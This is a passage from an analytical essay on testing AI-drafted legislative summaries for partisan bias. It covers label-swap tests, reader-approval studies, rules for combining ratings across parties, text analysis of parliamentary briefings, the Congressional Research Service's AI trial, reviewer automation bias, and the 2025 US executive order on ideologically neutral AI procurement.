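If only 10% of the summaries mention the three-day deadline, whichever party sponsors the bill, the gap is zero and the model passes, even though 90% of the summaries omit a provision that the opponents rely on. The test cannot detect omissions that are equally common under both party labels, so the tester also has to compare the summaries with a list of important provisions and arguments.

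A developer also cannot tell from a gap alone which figure is wrong. Making the model include the objection 48% of the time under both labels would close the gap in the example and treat the parties equally, but it would make the summaries worse.

A model may also favour a policy rather than a party. If it plays down objections to every bill that tightens voting rules, swapping the sponsor's party will not reveal this. The tester can write a mirror bill that abolishes a photo identification rule, and check whether the summaries mention its main objection, that impersonation would become easier, as often as they mention the main objection to the original bill. This comparison is less controlled because the two bills have different texts, and one objection may be easier to summarize.

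Finally, a model may infer a sponsor's party from clues other than the label, such as the sponsor's name, state or choice of title. It may also identify the sponsor of a real bill from its training data. If both versions of the source contain the same clues, changing the label may have little effect even on a model that favours one party. Testers can reduce the problem by inventing the sponsors and using bills introduced after the model's training ended.

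## Judging impartiality with readers and text analysis

A label-swap test can show that a model treats two parties' bills alike, but not whether members of both parties would trust its summaries. A research service depends on that trust, so it could ask readers from each party to judge the summaries. It could also analyse the language of hundreds of briefings together, which might reveal differences in how they treat the parties that nobody would notice in a single briefing. Neither method relies on a grader model to decide what is fair.

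### Asking readers whether an answer is slanted

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study of how Americans perceive political slant in language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them.

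*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The 30 questions covered topics such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but even Democrats saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. Raters considered OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least.

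The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study because Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to report that the answers favoured their own side. If each party had seen bias only against itself, the ratings might have reflected the readers' partisanship more than any slant in the models' answers.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw this answer as left-leaning. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that there was no consensus.

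Telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant that readers perceived, particularly among Republicans, and made people more willing to trust and use the models. However, the neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and a model can add those words to a summary of the voter identification bill and still leave out the free card and the three-day deadline. Readers who do not know the bill might approve of the new tone and still not notice the omissions.

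Hall described a later round of the study, from late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. This time raters judged xAI's Grok the most left-leaning, and Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers that raters had judged unslanted. This suggests people want more than agreement with their own views, although someone who likes an answer may be quicker to call it neutral.

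Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat often, and Hall told Harrison that models could not yet predict readers' perceptions accurately. A more recent paper, *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), tested whether models could rewrite partisan news so that readers from the other party would be more receptive. The rewrites worked only when they changed an article's ideological framing, not when they just softened its language, and the models overestimated how well their rewrites would work. A research service therefore cannot save money by asking a model to predict readers' reactions instead of surveying them.

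### Approval from people who disagree

In the main 2026 follow-up, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues looked for answers that people on opposite sides of an issue would both approve of, rather than asking which party an answer favoured.

The study took 200 questions on 20 contested US issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), so 0.68 does not mean 68% of people approved.

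| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued for that side. The two sides rated Grok's usual answers almost as evenly as the balanced ones, but both liked them less. Developers have since replaced these models, so the result for the balanced format will probably stay valid longer than the ranking of the models.

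Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue because party is an imperfect guide to it. Views on trade unions and the death penalty, for example, had little to do with where people stood on the general liberal–conservative scale. A service testing a summary of the voter identification bill should likewise ask raters whether they support the bill, since some Democrats support it and some Republicans oppose it. The service would still need to record raters' party, because complaints of bias will usually come from a party.

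### Combining the parties' ratings

Suppose 80% of one party's raters and 40% of the other's approve of summary A. Summary B gets 58% and 56%. A service that wants to publish the better summary could compare either the averages or the lower figures:

average: A = (80 + 40) ÷ 2 = 60, B = (58 + 56) ÷ 2 = 57

lower figure: A = 40, B = 56.

The average favours A because enthusiasm in one party makes up for rejection in the other. The lower figure favours B. Researchers who design group recommendation software call this rule "least misery" because it treats a group as only as satisfied as its least satisfied member (*Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, 2023).

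Stray and colleagues used a third rule. They first discarded any answer if another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. From the rest, they chose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides. Without the first step, a terrible summary that only 10% of each party approves could win, because it has no gap. A and B each do better than the other with one side, so both remain after the first step, and B wins because its gap is 2 points and A's is 40.

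This rule can produce odd choices when there are only a few drafts. If one summary gets 70% approval from one party and 50% from the other, and a second summary gets 49% and 51%, the rule picks the second, even though approval is 21 points lower in one party and only one point higher in the other. Comparing each summary's lower figure would favor the first, by 50% to 49%, which seems more sensible.

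The number of raters also matters. If 100 people from each party rate each summary, and different people rate A and B, A's three-point lead in the average has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, and B's 16-point lead in the lower figure has a margin of about 14. The survey would give fairly good evidence that B is more acceptable to the party that dislikes A, but almost no evidence about which summary has the higher average.

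### When every party has a veto

Suppose the service publishes a summary only if its lower approval figure is at least 50%. Summary A fails, and would still fail if the first party's approval rose from 80% to 100%. Either party can therefore block a summary on its own.

This protects a minority. If the service weighted the average by seats and the first party held three-quarters of them, A would score 70 and B 57.5, so the majority could regularly get the summaries it preferred. But a party's raters could also abuse a veto by rejecting every summary that reports the seven police cases until the service stopped reporting them. Party staff would have a stronger motive to do this than anonymous members of the public.

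The veto becomes harder to live with as the number of parties grows. If each party has a 10% chance of rejecting any fair summary, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept it is

two parties: 0.9² = 81%

seven parties: 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

A party with three seats could also block a summary that every other party accepted.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, applied the lowest-figure rule in a real conflict. In 2024 they helped more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agree on joint statements. For each proposed statement s, they calculated

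lowest agreement(s) = the minimum of a(s, G) across all groups G,

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with it. After a language model had combined the most widely accepted proposals into clearer statements, at least 84% of participants on each side supported the final versions. These were people already working for peace, so rival parties in a legislature might well agree on less.

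Konya and colleagues also found a problem with dividing people by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side. A statement that both sides supported could fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would reject it. They therefore added a second method, which the social network X uses to decide which reader-written notes to show under posts. It estimates each vote as

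vote ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ × fₛ.

Here μ is how readily people agree in general, iₚ is how readily this person does, and iₛ is how much support the statement gets regardless of side. The last term compares the person's position on the main line of disagreement (fₚ) with the statement's slant (fₛ) and is positive when they match. The method can thus be used to identify a statement that has support on both sides, without giving each subgroup a veto.

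However, iₛ does not always favour summary B. In the simple case of two exactly opposed parties, it follows the midpoint between their approval rates, which is 60 for A and 57 for B. Konya and colleagues also penalized statements for slant, which would count heavily against A.

A legislature with many parties could instead make a party's power to block a summary depend on its size. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, 2025) describes a rule under which a group can block an option that all its members reject if the group is large enough and, roughly, willing to accept enough of the alternatives. A party that rejected everything would then lose its veto, and a very small party could block a summary only with allies. The rule needs several drafts to choose from, but a model can write ten summaries of a bill almost as easily as one.

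### Accurate summaries that readers reject

All these rules assume that approval is a good sign of fairness. But readers may reject an accurate summary because they dislike the facts in it. Suppose a service tests two summaries of the voter identification bill that differ only in whether they include the police counts of nine, four and seven cases. These approval figures are invented:

| Summary | Supporters of the bill | Opponents | Average | Lower figure |
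|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the police counts | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 55% |
| With the police counts | 45% | 65% | 55% | 45% |

Both ways of combining the ratings favour leaving out the briefing's best evidence. A service that followed them would look fairer to readers but be less objective.

Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Stray and colleagues found that conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers on abortion than for answers that argued their side. They attribute such large drops to readers who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

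Asking readers about fairness instead of approval does not solve the problem. Participants' ratings of approval, bias and fairness were closely correlated, as judgements of accuracy and fairness are in research on news. Participants apparently found answers that argued only for their own side about as fair as balanced answers, which they rated no more than 2% less fair on average. A service therefore cannot rely on one party's raters to identify a one-sided text, and needs to compare their ratings with the other party's.

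Readers' judgements still have some value despite this objection. Democrats saw a slant towards their own party, and most of the balanced answers did well with both sides. But both research teams chose questions that are mainly about values, so their results show little about how people react to a well-supported but unwelcome number. Hall accepts that what readers see as neutral may not be correct, and told Harrison that even a plain statement of facts might seem biased.

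Stray and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would make the most widely approved answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future research. I doubt this would always work for the voter identification bill, because a supporter who thinks the police miss most cases may consider the summary with the police counts the misleading one.

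It is better to check accuracy first and let readers choose only among versions that contain the same essential facts. Xia and colleagues scored accuracy and slant separately in their study of browser summaries. Their software's accuracy ratings matched people's for 94% of 880 sentences, but its ratings of ideological slant matched for only 80% of a smaller set of articles and summaries. Some of the gap may be because slant had five possible scores.

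Readers can still improve a summary whose facts are fixed. For example, supporters of the bill might accept the police counts if the text explained that they cover only recorded cases. The service should also ask raters for their reasons. Staff can check a complaint such as "It leaves out the free card" against the bill. They should not remove an accurate figure just because a rater says, "It should not mention the police."

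### Sun's analysis of immigration briefings

Text analysis looks for patterns in the writing itself, without using readers' reactions. The project closest to the work of a research service is Xinmei Sun's study of House of Commons Library briefings on immigration from 1999 to 2024. Sun is the doctoral researcher who criticised British briefings for relying too much on competing quotations.

In *Measuring the impartiality of UK parliamentary research services*, Sun (2025) defines impartiality as presenting information "without privileging a particular party or expressing personal opinions". This is narrower than the Library's standard, which also covers the choice of evidence and the quality of confidential answers. The narrower definition has the advantage that a text can show signs of both party bias and personal opinion.

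Sun analyses semantic frames. A frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. "Say", "explain" and "claim" all evoke a Statement frame, which has a Speaker and a Message. "Approve", "blame" and "deplore" evoke a Judgement frame, in which a Cognizer judges an Evaluee. In "The charity deplores the three-day deadline", the charity is the Cognizer and the deadline is the Evaluee. A program called a parser can label the frames and roles in thousands of sentences.

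Sun plans to use these labels to study three features of the briefings, including how often competing frames appear. A briefing could describe the voter identification bill mostly in terms of crime or mostly in terms of obstacles to voting without using any loaded words.

Text analysis can also show whether an assistant treats sources from different parties alike. The parser can collect every Statement whose Speaker supports or opposes the bill, and an analyst can then compare the verbs. If "claim" introduced 5% of supporters' statements and 30% of opponents' statements, the difference would need an explanation. The frame label alone would not show this difference, because "explain" and "claim" belong to the same frame, so the analyst still has to compare the verbs themselves.

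The third feature is overt evaluation. A briefing may report that a charity deplores the deadline, but a judgement with no named source may be the author's own opinion. A search for words of praise and blame can miss less obvious evaluations. For example, in CAD26's *Book of Abstracts* (2026), from a conference on computer-assisted text analysis, Mengxuan Bai argues that the International Energy Agency's reports use "must" and "need to" to present policy choices as technical necessities.

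The years Sun chose allow a useful comparison because Labour governed until 2010 and the Conservatives led the government for most of the rest of the period. Briefings often report ministers' views, so if they gave Labour more space before 2010 and the Conservatives more space afterwards, the likely reason would be who held office. If one party got more space throughout, holding office would not explain it, and bias at the Library would be more likely.

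The project has not reached that point. Its first stage tests whether parsers are reliable enough. Sun presented the latest available results in December 2025 in a talk called *Reliability and applicability of frame-semantic parsing for corpus approaches to discourse analysis*. Sun labelled 300 sentences from the briefings by hand and compared the labels with those from two parsers, LOME and the Semantic Frame Transformer. Both parsers did worse on these sentences than their developers had reported for standard test data. Splitting sentences into smaller units helped most in finding frames that the parsers had missed. Correcting selected labels by hand and combining several tools also looked promising.

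Xinmei Sun's Lancaster University profile page still describes the work as a PhD project, and Sun does not appear to have published a finding on whether the Library's briefings are impartial.

Parser errors could create a false finding of bias. Suppose a parser finds 90% of the statements in short sentences but only 60% in long ones, and a set of briefings contains 100 statements from each side. If 80 of the supporters' statements are in short sentences and 80 of the opponents' are in long ones, the parser will find 84 from supporters and 66 from opponents. Supporters would seem to have 27% more statements than opponents. Sun's tests compare performance across sentence lengths, which would help detect this problem.

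The linguist Matteo Fuoli argued in a lecture at CAD26 that even a perfect parser could not show whether a difference in wording affects anyone, and he recommended combining text analysis with experiments on readers. A research service could run a cheap experiment on the verbs in its briefings. It would show half of a group of readers the sentence "Opponents claim that some voters would not get a card in time" and the other half the same sentence with "explain" instead of "claim", then ask all of them how likely they think the problem is.

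## Expert review of AI drafts in legislatures and ministries

A research service cannot test every briefing on readers, so most institutions rely on a simpler safeguard and have an expert read the machine's draft before it goes out. Staff at the Congressional Research Service reviewed 3,000 machine-written bill summaries and rejected more than 97% of them.

### The CRS trial of bill summaries

Twelve CRS analysts write the bill summaries on Congress.gov, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*. They cannot keep up, so thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. The CRS produced 6,500 summaries in fiscal 2024, according to an earlier issue. If the team was the same size then, each analyst wrote more than 500 on average that year, or about two every working day.

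Robert Newlen, then interim director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the service was looking at five AI models. He hoped to start using AI soon so that staff could spend more time on analysis, but said its summaries would have to meet a set of quality criteria. The CRS had already reviewed some AI-written bill summaries that Politico offered its subscribers, and Newlen said they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

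The CRS's own trial went no better. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in May that the CRS and LC Labs, a Library of Congress group that experiments with new technology, had tested six language models. Staff judged fewer than 3% of the 3,000 summaries acceptable. Karen Donfried, the CRS's current director, told a House committee on 25 June that the models had summarized about 1,000 bills and that reviewers had applied the CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

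Reports of the hearing differ on when the tests took place. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) says they lasted two years. According to First Branch Forecast, Donfried said that the products had come out over the last two years, but in her written testimony she dated the tests to fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). The written date is more credible because it fits Newlen's remarks of March 2024 and because LC Labs was already experimenting with bill summaries in January 2024.

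If the written date is right, even the newest product in the trial is now more than two years old. Donfried also said staff had used the free versions of popular products, which often run weaker models than the paid versions. The trial therefore shows little about what a leading model could do in December 2026. Committee members nevertheless took it as evidence about AI in general. FedScoop described them as "stunned", and one said the result showed that policymakers should not have a false sense of security about AI's accuracy.

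### What a pass rate of 3% leaves open

The published figure does not show how many summaries were biased. A summary could fail because it was inaccurate, incoherent, irrelevant or not objective, and neither Newlen nor the reports of the hearing give separate figures for each reason. The table shows three invented sets of results that would each produce a pass rate of about 3%.

| Possible result | Accurate | Coherent | Relevant | Objective | Met all four |
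|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy was a problem | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| All four were equally difficult, and failures were independent | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 3% |
| Only objectivity was a problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The last row is unlikely, since models of that period often made factual mistakes about legislation. The first row is possible, and in that case the trial would have found no partiality. One representative told the hearing he was concerned about partisan answers from chatbots, but the overall pass rate neither supports nor weakens that concern.

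The figure may also hide differences between the products that would matter to an institution choosing one. Six products summarizing 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, not 3,000, so some products must have skipped some bills. At most 90 summaries were acceptable. If each product wrote 500 summaries and one product wrote all the acceptable ones, its pass rate would be up to 18% and the others' would be zero.

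Newlen did not report how many of the analysts' own first drafts would have passed the same review. Colleagues and managers correct human drafts too, and some would fail without those edits. The human pass rate would surely have been far above 3%, but without the actual figure nobody can tell how strict the reviewers were.

A draft can also be unfit to publish but still save time. Suppose an analyst needs 120 minutes to write a summary from scratch and 30 minutes to check a machine's draft. If she has to discard 97% of the drafts and start again, the average time per summary is

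30 + 0.97 × 120 ≈ 146 minutes,

which is worse than having no assistant. If she can instead repair each faulty draft in 45 minutes, the average is

30 + 0.97 × 45 ≈ 74 minutes.

The pass rate is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the CRS would have to time its analysts and record what they changed.

Some of the failures may have come from the task the models received. CRS summaries also cover a bill's effect on current law, and the accounts of the trial do not say whether staff gave the models that law as well as the bill.

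### Dividing the work into steps

After the trial, the CRS stopped asking AI for whole summaries and looked at the steps analysts take to write one. In the first half of fiscal 2026, it drew up a detailed plan for seven uses of AI, with estimates of the costs and the time the plan might save. Donfried expects these uses to let current staff write significantly more summaries.

She described one of the seven at the hearing, according to excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration. Analysts give priority to bills about to reach the floor for debate, and an AI tool could identify those bills. This is much safer than using a model to write, because if the tool wrongly predicts that a bill will reach the floor, an analyst only writes a summary a little earlier than necessary.

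Even this step could treat the parties differently. The majority party largely controls which bills reach the floor of the House, so a rule that puts those bills first mostly helps the majority's bills. The CRS has a good reason for the rule, because members need a summary most when they are about to vote, and the law requires summaries of bills that reach the floor. But Donfried also said that the service mainly needs help with the bills that never reach the floor. If machines eventually draft those summaries while analysts write the rest, the minority party's bills will have machine-drafted summaries more often than the majority's. A reviewer who compared only the machine's summaries of Democratic and Republican bills would miss this difference.

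The CRS already uses its Text Analysis Program, in development since 2011, to find bills with similar wording, including bills from earlier Congresses. An analyst could use it to find an earlier version of the voter identification bill and check whether the old and new summaries describe the same clause in the same way. That would be a useful test of impartiality if the earlier sponsor belonged to the other party. First Branch Forecast called the program's new version very sophisticated but underused by the CRS.

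Most of the plan depends on funding. The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million to set up a central AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). There it would develop models with its own training data, including confidential data where appropriate. One service would handle legislative data for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and another would help catalogue the Library's collections. The CRS has separately asked for a recurring $1.6 million to pay for five data scientists and AI developers.

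Newlen, now the acting Librarian of Congress, warned senators in May that the plan would very likely become obsolete if the CRS could not start it in fiscal 2027. First Branch Forecast predicted in June that the CRS would struggle to get the extra money. Donfried suggested at the hearing that money left over at the end of the year might pay for some of the steps.

The CRS also plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Legis1, a legislative news and data platform, describes this as a 12-month evaluation. The CRS does not seem to have published any results yet.

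Suppliers may replace the model behind a product several times during a year-long test, so a 12-month average could describe a mixture of models that nobody can use any more. The CRS could address this by recording the model version and date for every summary and testing each new version on the same set of bills. It should also report results for each of its four standards separately and include some summaries written by analysts, without telling the reviewers which are which.

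### An Australian trial with a human comparison

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, compared summaries by Meta's Llama 2 with summaries by its own staff. Both sets covered the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five assessors scored both sets without being told that a machine had written one of them.

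The staff's summaries received 81% of the available marks, and the model's received 47%. Staff scored higher on all five submissions. But they also lost almost a fifth of the marks, so a machine's pass rate is more informative when reported alongside one for people.

The assessors' comments are more useful than the scores, because the scores cover only five submissions and Llama 2 is now very old. The assessors found that the model's summaries missed emphasis, nuance and context, and sometimes the relevant point. They thought the summaries could create extra work, since staff would have to go back to the submissions to find what was missing.

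Such mistakes can bias a summary. Suppose an association of election officials writes that it supports voter identification "provided that voters have at least ten days to return with it". A summary that reports only the support omits the condition and presents a critic of the three-day deadline as a supporter of the bill. Assessors in the ASIC trial looked for things the regulator needed, such as mentions of ASIC and recommendations. The trial was not designed to detect such bias, and the assessors did not compare how the summaries treated opposing sides.

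### Checking the UK's Consult tool

Evaluations of Consult, the UK government's tool for sorting consultation responses into themes, have been much more favourable. In 2025 the government reported on its use in a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which received more than 2,000 responses. The tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials.

Sorting responses by theme is easier than summarizing, and an official can check it one response at a time by reading the response and deciding whether the tool's themes fit. Omissions are easier to see than in a summary of a long bill, because the whole source may be only a paragraph.

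A tool can agree with officials on most responses and still sort one side's responses badly. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a consultation on the voter identification bill, 900 in favour and 100 against. If the tool sorts every supporter correctly but misfiles 30 of the opponents, it agrees with officials on 97% of all responses but only 70% of those from opponents. The evaluation should therefore report agreement separately for supporters, opponents and any small group with special knowledge, such as the people who run polling stations.

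Agreement is also weaker evidence if the officials saw the tool's choice before making their own. Many responses could reasonably belong to either of two themes, and an official who sees one theme already selected has little reason to change it. In a better test, some officials would sort the responses without seeing the tool's answers.

The scale of the work limits how much anyone can check. In a later trial, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is

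22 × 3,600 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1.6 seconds per response,

so they cannot have read them all. Checking a sample is reasonable, but a purely random sample would contain few responses from small groups. If 30 of the 50,000 came from election officials, a random sample of 1,000 would probably include one or none of them. The checkers should pick out such groups and read all their responses.

The CRS has a similar tool that sorts public comments on proposed regulations into supportive, neutral and opposed, according to First Branch Forecast. A comment such as "Voters should show identification, but three days is too short" does not clearly fit any of these categories. If the tool counted all such comments as supportive, a member would be misled about how people had responded, even though a reviewer could defend each classification individually.

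### The House of Commons Library keeps a human author

The House of Commons Library's editorial policy has staff write and review everything the Library publishes, with AI only as an aid to research and editing. This involves people earlier than having a machine write the draft and a person approve it, although both arrangements have a human in the loop.

A researcher who writes a briefing on the voter identification bill has the bill in front of her, so she has to decide whether to mention the three-day deadline and knows if she left it out. A reviewer who receives a finished draft faces that decision only if she notices that the deadline is missing. The Library's rule therefore protects the choice of material better than approval at the end would. It also means someone can explain that choice if a member complains.

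An AI tool that finds the sources for a briefing may influence it before the author writes a word. A search that returned eight reports by supporters of a bill and two by opponents would give even a careful author an unbalanced set of sources. The author can reduce this risk by also searching without the tool and looking for sources from each side by name.

The second gap is that the rule covers publications but not confidential answers to members, which often only the author checks. An author who had a chatbot draft such an answer would then be the draft's only reviewer. A deadline too tight for a second reader also leaves the author less time to check the draft against its sources.

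### Why reviewers miss omissions

Suppose a model produces this summary of the voter identification bill:

> The bill would require voters to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person. Voters could get a free identity card. The bill would provide $30 million for the cards and for election offices.

An AI summary of an election bill can be neutral in wording and accurate in every sentence but omit the provisional ballot and its three-day deadline, which both sides need to know about. A reviewer who checks each sentence of the summary against the bill will miss this. The reviewer will find the omission only by going through the bill and checking whether each important provision appears in the summary.

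The first method catches invented statements and the second catches omissions. The second takes longer because the reviewer has to read the whole source. This hardly matters for a bill of four provisions, but reading a 900-page bill could use up most of the time the AI saved, so a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip the second method.

Reviewers may also defer to the draft. Psychologists call this automation bias and have observed it in pilots and doctors, who sometimes accept a machine's advice over evidence they could check themselves. This could get worse as models improve. A CRS analyst who rejects 97 summaries out of 100 expects the next one to be bad, but if 95 out of 100 are good, she may start to skim and miss some of the five bad ones.

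An institution can run an experiment to measure how much researchers defer to AI drafts. It gives 120 researchers the same bill and asks each to produce a finished summary. Half receive an AI draft that includes the bill's three-day deadline, and the other half receive the same draft without it. If the researchers decided for themselves what to include, the deadline would appear equally often in both groups' summaries.

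To take invented figures, suppose it appears in 90% of the first group's summaries and 55% of the second's. The draft has then changed how often it appears by 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 50 points.

A third group with no draft would show what researchers do unaided. If they included the deadline 85% of the time, the incomplete draft would have made the summaries worse than having no assistant. The institution could also tell half of each group that receives a draft that a colleague wrote it, to find out whether people trust a machine more or less than a person.

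Review can make a balanced set of draft summaries one-sided. Suppose that out of 1,000 drafts, 100 omit something important to the Democrats and another 100 omit something important to the Republicans. The reviewers know the Democrats' arguments better, so they correct 80 of the first group but only 40 of the second. The service then publishes 80 faulty summaries, 20 with omissions that matter to the Democrats and 60 with omissions that matter to the Republicans. Every correction was right, and the reviewers more than halved the number of faulty summaries, but the published set now favours the Democrats.

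A second reviewer may add little if both reviewers know the same arguments. If each catches 60% of omissions and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss only 16%. If they tend to miss the same things, they could miss close to 40%, as one reviewer would alone. A second reviewer who knows the other party's case well would be more useful than another colleague from the same team.

Reviewers could list the bill's important provisions and each side's main arguments before they read the draft, then check whether the draft includes them. This keeps the draft from influencing what they look for. For a long bill, they could divide the sections among themselves.

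Software can help here without writing anything. The House Clerk's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing law and how two versions of a bill differ (Committee on House Administration, July 2024). A reviewer could mark each change that the summary mentions, but would still have to decide which of the others were important enough to add.

### Whether slanted drafts change reviewers' minds

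Staff who work with a slanted assistant every day might gradually come to share its views, and would then be poor judges of its drafts. The best recent evidence suggests this effect is small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, users' opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

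This is reassuring about the opinions of researchers, who also know more about their subjects than most people do, but less so about their drafts. A researcher can oppose the voter identification bill throughout and still approve a summary without noticing that it omits the deadline. Every reader of the briefing then lacks the same fact.

The experiment also concerned a policy on which people already had views. A member of a legislature often asks for a briefing because she knows nothing about a bill, and the summary may be all she reads about it. The effect of an omission on her may therefore be larger than one point. To measure it, a research service could give readers either the complete summary or the one without the deadline, then ask what would happen to a voter who forgot her identification. Their answers would show gaps in knowledge that a question about their opinion of the bill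 could miss.

The gap between 1 and 21 points also suggests where review should concentrate. A draft that openly argues for the bill could persuade readers, but a reviewer can easily spot the argument. Occasional loaded words probably change opinions less than a full argument would. They are still worth removing, even if they persuade nobody, because members who notice them may stop trusting the service.

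### Drafts that nobody knows to review

Reviewers cannot take special care over an AI draft if they think a colleague wrote it. The "shadow AI" that parliamentary officials described in Rome therefore escapes this kind of review. The amendment summary from Representative Luna's office would have escaped it too if an aide had deleted the words "Claude responded". Luna said "most staff" use AI, according to FedScoop.

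For research services, personal accounts also put confidentiality at risk. Legis1 explains that the free versions of chatbots are not closed systems, so staff cannot use them for confidential congressional material. An analyst who pasted in a member's question could reveal it to the supplier. An analyst who feared punishment for this would have a reason to hide the chatbot's part in the draft, and the draft could then miss the review it most needs.

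Banning all AI would probably not stop undeclared use. Staff with a deadline in an hour are the most likely to turn to a chatbot, and a reviewer cannot reliably recognize its prose after a few edits. An approved tool that protects confidential material gives staff less reason to use their own accounts. It can also record its use automatically, so the institution does not depend on staff to declare it.

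Existing records are often too general to identify individual AI-assisted drafts. The US House adopted an AI policy in 2024 that requires an inventory of AI uses, and the Library of Congress had 15 uses in its own inventory that autumn, according to the Committee on House Administration. Such an inventory shows that an institution is trying AI for bill summaries, but not which summaries a model helped to write. The Commons does not even record whether its Public Bill Office staff use Copilot.

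Without such records, an institution can easily miss a decline in quality. Suppose 10% of human-written briefings omit a major argument, 30% of machine-drafted ones do, and a fifth of all briefings start with a machine. The overall rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

An auditor who read 100 briefings would expect to find the fault in about 14, compared with ten before AI drafting was introduced. That difference could easily be due to chance. If she knew which briefings began as AI drafts, she could read 100 of each kind and expect to find the fault in about 30 of the AI-drafted briefings and ten of the others. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

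A useful record would contain the model's name and version, its instructions and sources, its first draft, the published text and the reviewer's name. By comparing the draft with the published text, the institution could see what reviewers change and whether they more often correct faults that hurt one party than faults that hurt the other. If reviewers approve nearly every draft unchanged, the institution should test them with some deliberately faulty drafts.

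The record would need protection, since the instructions may contain a member's confidential question. A research service could let only a small internal team read it and publish only totals, such as the share of briefings that began with an AI draft and how often reviewers added a missing argument. Chile's document labels show that an institution can disclose AI's role in a text without revealing who requested it.

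## Laws and contracts that require neutral AI

Buyers can try to keep slant out of an AI product by requiring neutrality in the contract, in addition to having reviewers correct slanted drafts. The US government now requires such contract terms when its executive agencies buy language models.

### The 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agency heads to buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

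The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a speech in favour of a voter identification bill if a press officer asks for one.

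Vendors can also meet the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, this part of the order would allow a vendor to keep a slanted instruction in the system prompt if it disclosed the instruction.

One of the order's examples of bias is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. People of any party could object to that as inaccurate. But DEI is the only ideology the order names, and the order defines it to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. If a charity opposed the voter identification bill as an example of systemic racism, an impartial summary would report this argument and attribute it to the charity. The order probably allows that, because the user supplied the source, but a cautious vendor might still train its model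 to avoid the phrase "systemic racism".

### What vendors must disclose

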